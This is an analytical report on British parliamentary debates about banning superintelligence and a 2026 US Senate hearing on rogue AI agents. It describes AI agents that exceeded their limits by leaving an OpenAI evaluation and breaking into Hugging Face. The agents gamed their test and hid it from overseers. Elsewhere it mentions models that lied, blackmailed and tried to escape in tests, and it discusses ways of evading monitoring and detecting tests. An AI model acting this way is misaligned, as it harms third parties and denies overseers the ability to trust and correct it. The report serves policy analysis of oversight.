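Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on 8 January by asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, shows that he based his question on a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems". Fairfax wanted ministers to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international ban. He feared that only about five years remained to act.

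Most speakers shared Fairfax's worry, but several moved on to more familiar ones. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, spoke about talking teddy bears as well as superintelligence. Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, cited experts who doubt that language models can reach human-level intelligence, and spent most of her time on power cuts and damaged undersea cables. Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, warned about dependence on American suppliers. She argued that AI would evade control because "we have designed systems in which no one is responsible". Her argument was closer to Fairfax's concern than the others' were, since a state that cannot inspect or replace a system will also struggle to correct it.

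Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted an inquiry to set limits on what AI may do before anyone could build systems that exceed them. As a British precedent, she cited the inquiry into human embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s. It proposed that scientists should not keep embryos alive beyond 14 days, at a time when they could do so for only about two days.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, took up her example on 29 January, when he asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard, he argued that companies were racing because their rivals were, and that no country would benefit from losing control of its own weapons or power grid. Governments had agreed to cut nuclear weapons during the Cold War and later to ban chemical ones. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, added the 1987 Montreal Protocol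 on the ozone layer, which he said every country had signed within two years, though it took until 2009 for every country to join.

Some peers accepted that superintelligence was dangerous but doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, thought nobody could enforce one. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on giving the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, a legal right to examine them. Lord Markham, a Conservative, said superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it than about the West doing so.

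Markham was attacking a "one-sided moratorium", which Hunt had not proposed. His point about secrecy does apply to an international agreement, but Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, had partly answered it three weeks earlier. The most advanced systems depend on scarce chips and huge data centres, which governments can monitor. That would make it very hard for al-Qaeda to train a frontier model today. Markham's objection will be stronger if training becomes much cheaper.

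On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected superintelligence. According to Hansard, Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years". Leong's answer had been less definite, but he did not correct her. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, then said that most experts predicted artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and asked why small British AI firms were not winning government contracts. Leong did not correct him either. The remaining questions included two about jobs and skills.

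### How accurately peers quoted the experts

Peers were less reliable on details, but they were right about the most important fact. Leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

| Claim | Speaker | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25% | Fairfax | Dario Amodei gave this range for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which need not mean extinction |
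| A majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Lord Strasburger | 48% did, and the median estimate was 5%; a separate question about losing control had a median of 10% |
| Amodei admits that "we understand only 3%" of how AI systems work | Clement-Jones | Amodei said "maybe" 3%, as Goldsmith had quoted him three weeks before |
| Early examples of "super AI" threatened to blackmail their programmers | Bishop of Hereford | Ordinary models did so in fictional test scenarios |
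| The head of Google DeepMind would back a pause if all other companies and countries joined | Hunt, Foster | Accurate, including the condition |
| General AI is still at the lowest of five levels | Tarassenko | Google DeepMind researchers gave that rating to the chatbots of 2023 |
| Most experts expect artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all | Ranger | He named no source; a large survey of researchers in 2023 gave even odds by 2047 for machines that beat people at every task |

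The errors tended to favour the speaker's own case. Peers who wanted a ban made the danger sound larger or better established, while Tarassenko, who opposed a moratorium, relied on a rating that was more than two years old. Fairfax also dropped the words "potential future" when he repeated McCallum's warning in his speech. The House heard correctly that serious people are worried, but a peer could easily have left thinking that experts agree on the odds. Only Tarassenko described the range of opinion, from Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, to Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer of neural networks, who thinks systems built on language are a long way from it.

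Peers gave particular weight to warnings from company heads. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried," said Baroness Cass, a paediatrician. It is reasonable to take notice when people warn about their own products, although such warnings also advertise the products' power. A select committee could have asked Amodei what his estimate of 10% to 25% covered and how he had arrived at it, but peers could not question him in a debate.

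### What ministers answered

Ministers said in all three discussions that they took the risks seriously, but they made no commitment on superintelligence. Leong told Fairfax that the government preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use", through the existing regulators for each industry. Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had several layers and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything.

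Like IBM's proposal to the US Senate, this approach does not cover models that misbehave before anyone outside the company uses them. Ministers relied on the AI Security Institute to fill this gap. They said it had tested more than 30 models and was distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. However, companies give it access voluntarily, and it has no power to stop a release.

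Baroness Lloyd, replying to Hunt's debate, said she could not speculate about future legislation and did not mention a moratorium. In February Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might follow California in making developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk before releasing a model. Leong replied by giving the number of people the government planned to train in AI skills.

### Yampolskiy and Mollick before the committee

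On 17 December 2025, three weeks before Fairfax's debate, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two professors by video link from the United States. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is known for arguing that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school studies how AI affects work and education. The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) is a transcript of the session that neither members nor witnesses have had the chance to correct.

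Baroness Lawrence, a Labour peer, asked whether big technology companies could regulate themselves. Mollick and Yampolskiy both said no. Mollick thought that the companies wanted to grow and could not foresee every effect of their products. He said the people behind ChatGPT had no idea that it would disrupt education. Yampolskiy said that trustworthy companies would not be enough, because none had published even "a rigorous blog post" on how to control a superintelligence. He added that existing models had lied, tried to escape and resorted to blackmail in tests and that companies released them anyway, which Lawrence called "scary stuff".

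Lord Murray, a Conservative, asked each witness for a ten-year forecast and how certain they were of it. Yampolskiy said prediction markets pointed to human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. He put the chance of that at about 90%, without explaining how he got the figure, and expected superintelligence to follow soon through automated AI research. He would not say how it might harm people, which left the committee with no mechanism to examine. He thought humans could no more anticipate its methods than squirrels can anticipate ours, which may be true.

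Murray then asked, "How do you stop it being developed?" Yampolskiy said that no single tool could. He suggested appealing to the self-interest of company heads, banning development wherever a government has authority, and steering companies towards narrow systems such as Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He said regulators could recognise an attempt at general superintelligence by the variety of its training data. But ordinary chatbots already learn from data on almost every subject, so the test would catch them too. Yampolskiy admitted that such measures would "at best" delay the problem.

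Mollick was wary of forecasts in either direction. In a 2022 tournament, leading forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI insiders gave it about 8%, but systems from two companies then did so. He expected AI to remain "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and thought it would disrupt work and education even if development stopped that day. He could not dismiss the chance of a massively destructive superintelligence, but said he did not know enough to estimate it.

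Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had just received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing against superintelligence. He linked the subject to the right to life and asked the witnesses to rate their concern from one to ten. "Eleven," said Yampolskiy. Mollick chose "a four or a five" but told members not to let that discourage them from "listening to the 11s". Yampolskiy later remarked that their average was about eight. The average is not very informative, because the two disagreed about whether superintelligence was likely at all. Mollick doubted that it was, and was concerned mainly because so many specialists were worried and the stakes were so high.

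Lord Dholakia, a Liberal Democrat, finished by asking each witness for two recommendations. Yampolskiy wanted the government to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat and to ban its development, at home and if possible worldwide. He would allow research to resume if someone found a way to control it indefinitely. Mollick recommended an expert body that would follow the newest models closely and help the government respond quickly to harms. He also wanted public investment in a few promising uses, such as AI tutors.

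Members asked about timing, company conduct and what to do, but not about liability or China. They gave Yampolskiy far more room to explain a warning of catastrophe than Altman or Clark had received in Congress. But they seldom challenged him, and nobody asked what the 90% figure was based on or how far laboratory tests of blackmail support predictions about superintelligence.

The committee heard a more technical account on 14 January from Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript, Serban called existing models "brittle black boxes" and said researchers had seen them deceive people and seek power. He said the models could cause catastrophe if left unchecked. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, called Serban's account "absolutely fantastic" and asked how to legislate for guardrails. Serban said guardrails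 should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, leaks of private data, and unhealthy emotional bonds with chatbots. When Baroness Kennedy, a barrister, asked whether developers of the underlying models should have specific legal duties to avoid risks to human rights, all three witnesses on the panel agreed that they should.

### What reached the committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The summary focuses on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples are sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

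Yampolskiy's main request nevertheless appears among the recommendations. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the committee's proposal to prohibit the development of "very powerful AI systems" that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including systems able to evade human control. The committee gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. In one respect the proposal goes further than Yampolskiy, who asked only for a ban on superintelligence. The committee left the exact list of prohibited systems to a public consultation.

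The scope of the proposed ban is unclear. It could cover all artificial general intelligence, which several companies are openly trying to build, or only systems shown to be dangerous. The narrower ban would require a test for danger that works before or during training, since the committee wants to prohibit development as well as release. Yampolskiy's evidence included little that would help in designing such a test.

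Other evidence from the winter sessions also resembles parts of the report. The committee wants developers to carry out due diligence, as Kennedy's witnesses had agreed they should. It also favours codes of practice that a regulator can update faster than Parliament can pass laws, which would partly meet Mollick's demand for speed. These similarities do not prove that the winter evidence influenced the committee, because many other witnesses could have prompted the same ideas.

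The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended banning superintelligence but did not mention superintelligence in either its summary or its press release. The press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), suggests bans on subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data.

The inquiry's original scope explains much of this emphasis. In July 2025, months before it heard Yampolskiy, the committee set out to look particularly at privacy and the use of data, and at discrimination and bias, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. But its formal remit is human rights in general, so it could have given extinction risk more space. As Swayne pointed out, extinction would plainly violate the right to life. A week before the committee's report appeared, the UN human rights chief, Volker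 Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, as Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports.

The balance of evidence pushed in the same direction as the scope. Other witnesses included privacy campaigners, Ofcom, the data protection and equality regulators, Meta and Microsoft. The harms they discussed had identifiable victims. Going by its contents list, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report devotes about seven pages of its section on risks to equality, privacy and remedies, and about four to all other rights combined.

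Some human rights specialists would defend that order of priorities on principle. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that talk of runaway systems draws attention away from what AI is already doing to people, and favours technical fixes over accountability. This is a good reason to cover present harms thoroughly but a weaker one to play down future harms, because human rights law also obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives.

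The omission looks more like a decision about presentation. The committee is unlikely to have thought the catastrophic risk too small to matter, since it recommended a ban. By September Sobel was its chair, and he had introduced his own bill against superintelligence the day before the committee agreed its report. The committee has not explained the choice, but as a cross-party body it may have expected ministers to listen more readily to proposals about hiring software and facial recognition.

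### The campaign behind the warnings

Much of the parliamentary interest followed organised lobbying by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Fairfax thanked it for helping him prepare his speech. Hunt and Foster thanked it for its support, and Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited its advisers for her statement that no technical solution was in sight. According to Clement-Jones, more than 100 parliamentarians backed its campaign by late January. The campaign also called for licences for advanced AI and proof of safety before release.

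The speeches show some signs of shared material. Goldsmith warned on 8 January against being left "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and Foster warned three weeks later against "scrambling with retroactive fixes". Foster had been at the first debate and may have remembered the phrase. Peers have few research staff and routinely use briefings from outside groups. The Institution of Engineering and Technology had also briefed them for the January debate.

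ControlAI chose which existing warnings to stress. On its website, *Superintelligent AI* says in its headline that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement was more careful. Its signatories put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but did not say that the risks were equally large. A committee might have questioned a witness who made the same leap, but a group that supplies material for speeches does not face that questioning.

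It is hard to say how many minds the briefings changed. Zelizer's experiment with American state legislators found that private briefings influenced only those who already leaned towards a bill. ControlAI probably did more to organise sympathetic peers than to convert sceptical ones. Fairfax had worried about machine intelligence since his twenties, while Tarassenko and Markham heard the same warnings and still opposed a moratorium.

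### Sobel's bill and the government's refusal

On 8 September, Sobel gave the campaign a specific proposal by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, explains that it would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for legislation they propose. Bills introduced this way rarely pass without government help. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the bill to a similar effort in the United States.

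Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter. Its signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Foster and Goldsmith, who had both spoken in January, also signed. The signatories made up only about one in 20 members of the two Houses, but they were unusually senior for a proposal this drastic.

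The letter came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments that month to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". But the peers had been making the same demands since January, so the attack cannot explain why they took up the subject. At most, it gave an existing campaign a better moment to present its bill, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

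The government said the bill was not the right approach. In July 2024 it had itself told Parliament that it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced any. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the human rights committee in October 2025 that the government's planned bill would deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness complained that this was too narrow to manage systems such as ChatGPT. Fairfax and Hunt were asking for rules on those future models, so the delay disappointed both them and those who wanted a broader bill.

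The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November. The government's two-month deadline for answering the human rights committee fell at about the same time, while a Commons business committee was finishing a separate inquiry into AI safety. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that ministers had made no commitments when that deadline passed.

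## The US Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face gave British campaigners a better moment to present a bill they already wanted. It also led to a US Senate investigation and then, on 30 September 2026, to a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Witnesses at the hearing could describe a case in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control on a limited scale, which earlier witnesses had warned senators might one day happen.

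### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents left an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share code and AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

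Only 7% of the agents were involved, but they made up more than half of those on the board. The other 93% are weak evidence of good behaviour, because many of them may never have come across the board.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test and spent days hiding it. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". In a letter to OpenAI, the office of Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that the agents recognised that their conduct was out of bounds and that none alerted a human.

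OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. They first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, recounts that an OpenAI team saw one of them do so but did not understand what it meant. Casar's letter says that security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that evaluations continued each time. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, and the agents soon had a new message board. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said it suspected an autonomous agent. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day, and acknowledged it publicly on 21 July.

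Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams called the attack "serious and costly", though less severe than a plane crash. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its frontier models until it had improved security. It also promised to monitor its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

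### What METR could see

Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's own report and from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Semafor reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agent runs.

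OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. A letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites reporting by *The New York Times* that investigators received data on only one week. The letter adds that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. METR's figures are therefore good evidence of what happened in the attack it examined, but they may understate how often agents escaped.

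If other groups of agents had been active for weeks, the claim that the incident was a one-off would be weaker, and fixing the flaws behind one attack would not remove the tendency to cheat and hide it. OpenAI is best placed to know how many such groups there were. The Hugging Face attack became public partly because it had a victim outside the company.

### Hawley's sixteen questions

Josh Hawley, who had pressed Sam Altman on lawsuits in 2023, now chaired the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. According to the Deccan Chronicle, he opened an investigation in a letter to Altman dated 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence". He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had kept testing after detecting rogue behaviour. He complained that the company's report "redacted many important details" and that the outside investigators had seen too little.

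Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions about the incident, the steps it took afterwards and its handling of rogue AI activity, and wanted answers by 1 October. He also demanded internal communications, technical information, company policies and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he asked what might happen if agents broke into banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure. He then asked the question that would dominate the hearing: "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

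Hawley had justified the investigation by citing a much larger danger. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him telling Altman that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment research. Hawley repeated the warning accurately, unlike Blumenthal in May 2023. But in the same letter Hawley turned to the question of who pays, and the remedy he proposed was better suited to smaller harms.

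Hawley acted seven weeks after OpenAI admitted the attack. By then the company had published its report, and another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning that went viral. Casar had already asked for hearings in August. The break-in gave lawmakers something concrete to investigate, but judging by the timing, the insiders' warnings seem to have helped make it urgent.

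Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, also pressed OpenAI, asking it to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Blumenthal sent questions with a deadline of 24 September. TechSpot reported that they covered earlier containment failures, the websites agents used to coordinate, and the limits on independent investigators. These questions addressed the technical problem more directly than Hawley's closing question, because the answers would show whether OpenAI could reliably contain its agents.

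### Painter and Hobbhahn: what agents already do

Five witnesses testified under oath. One of them, Chris Painter, who had answered a question in Sacramento two years earlier about how much safety tests cost, explained an attack. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems do. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he asked for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them.

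The proposal is modest, and it addresses a gap the attack exposed. California's SB 53 is supposed to alert the state to such incidents, but officials had decided this one fell below its threshold. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knew the full scale of the problem because companies might never report many incidents.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, by which he means models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals. He told senators that researchers already see such behaviour and called the recent incidents "our warning shots".

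Hobbhahn's main claim was that models are improving faster than the methods for keeping them aligned. His *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) supports this with an exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude had to speed up the code for training a small AI model. Claude made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. It also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An unreleased OpenAI model had produced a machine-verified resolution of Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem about how fluids move.

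These figures strongly support the part of his claim about capabilities, but they don't measure progress in alignment, for which no comparable scale exists. Without one, he cannot show how fast the gap between the two is growing. The attack is still good evidence that alignment methods were inadequate for agents already in use.

Hobbhahn asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published the day before the hearing, argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the attack, so the pre-release check that Dario Amodei had recommended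 to senators in 2023 would not have covered it.

Hobbhahn also wanted companies to monitor their models during training and internal use, keep the models' written reasoning readable, and make training as predictable as other branches of engineering. Apollo could gain work from a rule requiring embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a voluntary version that began in November, with six Apollo staff spending four months inside OpenAI. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its access, which should help readers judge its findings. But the arrangement depends on OpenAI's consent, whereas Hobbhahn had asked for a legal requirement.

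### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the future of AI at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. His spoken statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave the hearing's fullest account of how the attack might foreshadow something much worse.

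Kokotajlo began with the companies' plans, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to build superintelligence and intend to get there by automating AI research. AI already writes almost all the code at companies like these, and they are starting to train it to do the rest of the research process. He put the chance that they automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, which he called a personal guess. The estimate did not cover superintelligence or disaster.

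He said the people in charge now resemble managers with AI employees. Once AI does the research, they would be more like the board of directors of a company that employs only AI. They would rely on AI-written explanations to know what was going on, while groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face did the work. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he already "barely" looks at raw code.

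That would be safe enough if the agents reliably did what people wanted. But Kokotajlo pointed out that models sometimes pursue other goals and hide it, and that the agents in the attack knew they were exceeding their task. They had apparently gone through some alignment training and got reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He thought companies in a hurry were prone to mistake "duct tape" for a solution.

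He then argued that people are losing the ability to notice such problems. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so test results will soon reveal almost nothing about how they act elsewhere. For the past few years, researchers have been able to follow models' thinking through their written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming harder to use. And as models become superhuman at hacking, they may get better at hiding what they have done. If companies hand research over to models anyway, a misaligned one could help design its successors without anyone realising.

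The argument is coherent, but some of its steps are better supported than others. The attack clearly shows agents pursuing the wrong goal and concealing it. It is weaker evidence that people can no longer detect such behaviour. OpenAI's staff and security systems picked up signs in May, June and July, but the company failed to understand or act on them. Investigators could later reconstruct much of what happened because the agents had left thousands of readable messages. So far, the worse failure was in responding to warnings. Kokotajlo can reply that this strengthens his case, since an organisation that misses obvious signs is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

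His claim about testing is also a little too strong, since a bad result would still be informative.

The largest uncertainty is whether automated research would also speed up work on safety. If AI could find better ways to detect and correct misalignment, people might keep up. Kokotajlo's answer, in his statement, is that they would have to trust explanations written by the systems they were trying to check. That is a serious difficulty, although people can sometimes verify a result that they could not have found themselves. Some people hope instead that humanity will have plenty of its own AI to fight rogue AI. Semafor judged that this idea had just failed a real-world test. A single failure at a company that missed its own warnings can't settle whether the idea would work, but it does show that owning powerful AI is not enough.

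### His two proposals

Kokotajlo first asked for transparency. He said that there had been several rogue groups of agents, including at least one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that METR was allowed to investigate only one incident. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted companies to give outside parties their incident logs and information that would help measure and predict how quickly AI is improving. They would also have to show how much computing power they devote to alignment and control.

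Kokotajlo also wanted the government to shift computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development. Cutting that share to 10%, his example, would free about 40% of their total capacity for customers and safety research. He said this would "significantly slow down" the race, and that the slowdown could be checked by tracking companies' progress towards automated research.

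The proposal has a practical advantage over a pause because companies could go on selling their products and might even lower their prices. It would also restrict the computing power available for experiments, which is a real bottleneck. But a regulator would have to decide which work counts as AI research and development. Safety researchers also train and test models, and a company could label an ordinary experiment as safety work. Cutting research computing by four-fifths might also slow progress by less than that, because researchers might use what remained more efficiently.

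### Ohm and Gaudette: the law and the water supply

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that victims of an attack can already try to sue for negligence or under product liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. He praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. But he expected confusing court decisions for some time and told senators that they could not wait years for a complete system of AI law. Johnson (2026) likewise found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear answer.

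The main difficulty with criminal law is that hacking statutes traditionally require proof that a person meant to do wrong. If an agent breaks into a computer on its own, prosecutors may find no person who intended the break-in. Ohm proposed making developers strictly liable, regardless of intent, when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that people could sue the developers and users of an agent that carries out a cyberattack.

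Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial machinery from hackers, described a different kind of threat, using the example of a hacker's attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed the hacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, but the attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on such systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry".

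The Monterrey case is misuse, since the AI was helping the attacker. It belongs with the other testimony because a utility can use many of the same defences against a criminal with an AI assistant and an agent acting alone. Gaudette said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. He recommended updating the law on sharing information about cyberattacks and giving utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack. His proposals are the easiest from the hearing to carry out, but they would do little about agents that stay inside the company that built them.

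### What senators asked

Eight senators took part in the exchanges that journalists reported. The table shows which subjects they raised but not how often.

| Type | Senators and subjects |
|---|---|
| Technical mechanism | Gallego, on how to monitor reasoning that people cannot read |
| Likelihood and timing | Gallego, on how soon models would reason that way |
| Company conduct | Kim, on incidents that companies may not report; Moody, on transparency |
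| Legal liability | Hawley, on making developers pay for damage |
| Foreign competition | Scott, Ernst and Peters, on falling behind China; Gallego, on whether China would tolerate rogue agents |
| Present harms | Moody, on fraud and harm to children |

Some of the discussion was about new rules and fits none of the types. Kim thought voluntary commitments from companies were no longer enough. The day before, executives had signed one at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about laws on incident reporting. Blumenthal promoted a Hawley bill he had co-sponsored, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control.

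The senators already accepted that AI agents could misbehave, but they disagreed about what to do, and their positions did not fully follow party lines. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House, while Peters, a Democrat, shared the Republicans' worry about China.

### "If you break it, you pay for it"

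Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it." He compared AI agents to any other product and said that a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. He mocked executives for saying that their product was out of control and then saying "we're not responsible for it."

Hawley had supported letting people sue AI companies long before any agent attacked anyone. In May 2023, he asked Altman why Congress didn't simply let people sue his company, then added, "We can do that" (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*). He saw liability as a tool that Congress already knew how to use. The attack gave him a better example, and that week he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to hold developers and users of agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026,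 *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Hawley's slogan, that you pay for whatever you break, describes strict liability. The standard he set out was less strict, because he spoke of products made "in a reckless kind of way", and recklessness is much harder to prove. The difference matters even for the attack that prompted the hearing.

| Standard | What someone must prove | The Hugging Face attack |
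|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took too little care | A plausible case, given the missed warnings |
| Recklessness, as Hawley proposed | The developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Harder, since OpenAI says staff did not understand the warning in May |
| Strict liability, as Ohm proposed | The agent caused injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | Probably would not apply, as the harm was of another kind |
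| Traditional hacking offences | A person intended the break-in | Very hard, if the agents acted on their own |

Senators from both parties argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The argument is strong, partly because Congress would not have to write technical rules that soon go out of date, and companies, which know most about their own systems, would decide how to make them safer. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents. Agents that attack a website may have the same flaw as agents that could one day do something worse, so a company that fixes the flaw to avoid small claims could also reduce the larger danger.

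Deterrence weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss from paying claims is at most $10 billion. It would be commercially rational for the company to spend far too little on prevention. If the harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control, there may be no court to hear the claim.

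Liability also works slowly. A lead in AI brings a company money and influence immediately, while a judgment may come years later. Kokotajlo expects research to be automated in about the same time. A victim also has to know whom to sue. OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders, but if agents hid their tracks better, a victim might not be able to find out whose they were.

Legislators could correct some of these faults. They could require AI companies to carry insurance, so that insurers would demand safety measures in advance. They could also let courts award extra damages when a minor incident could easily have become a catastrophe. Courts can also act before harm occurs, as the group suing OpenAI in California wants. But an order against unauthorised access would be hard to enforce when a company doesn't know that its agents have escaped.

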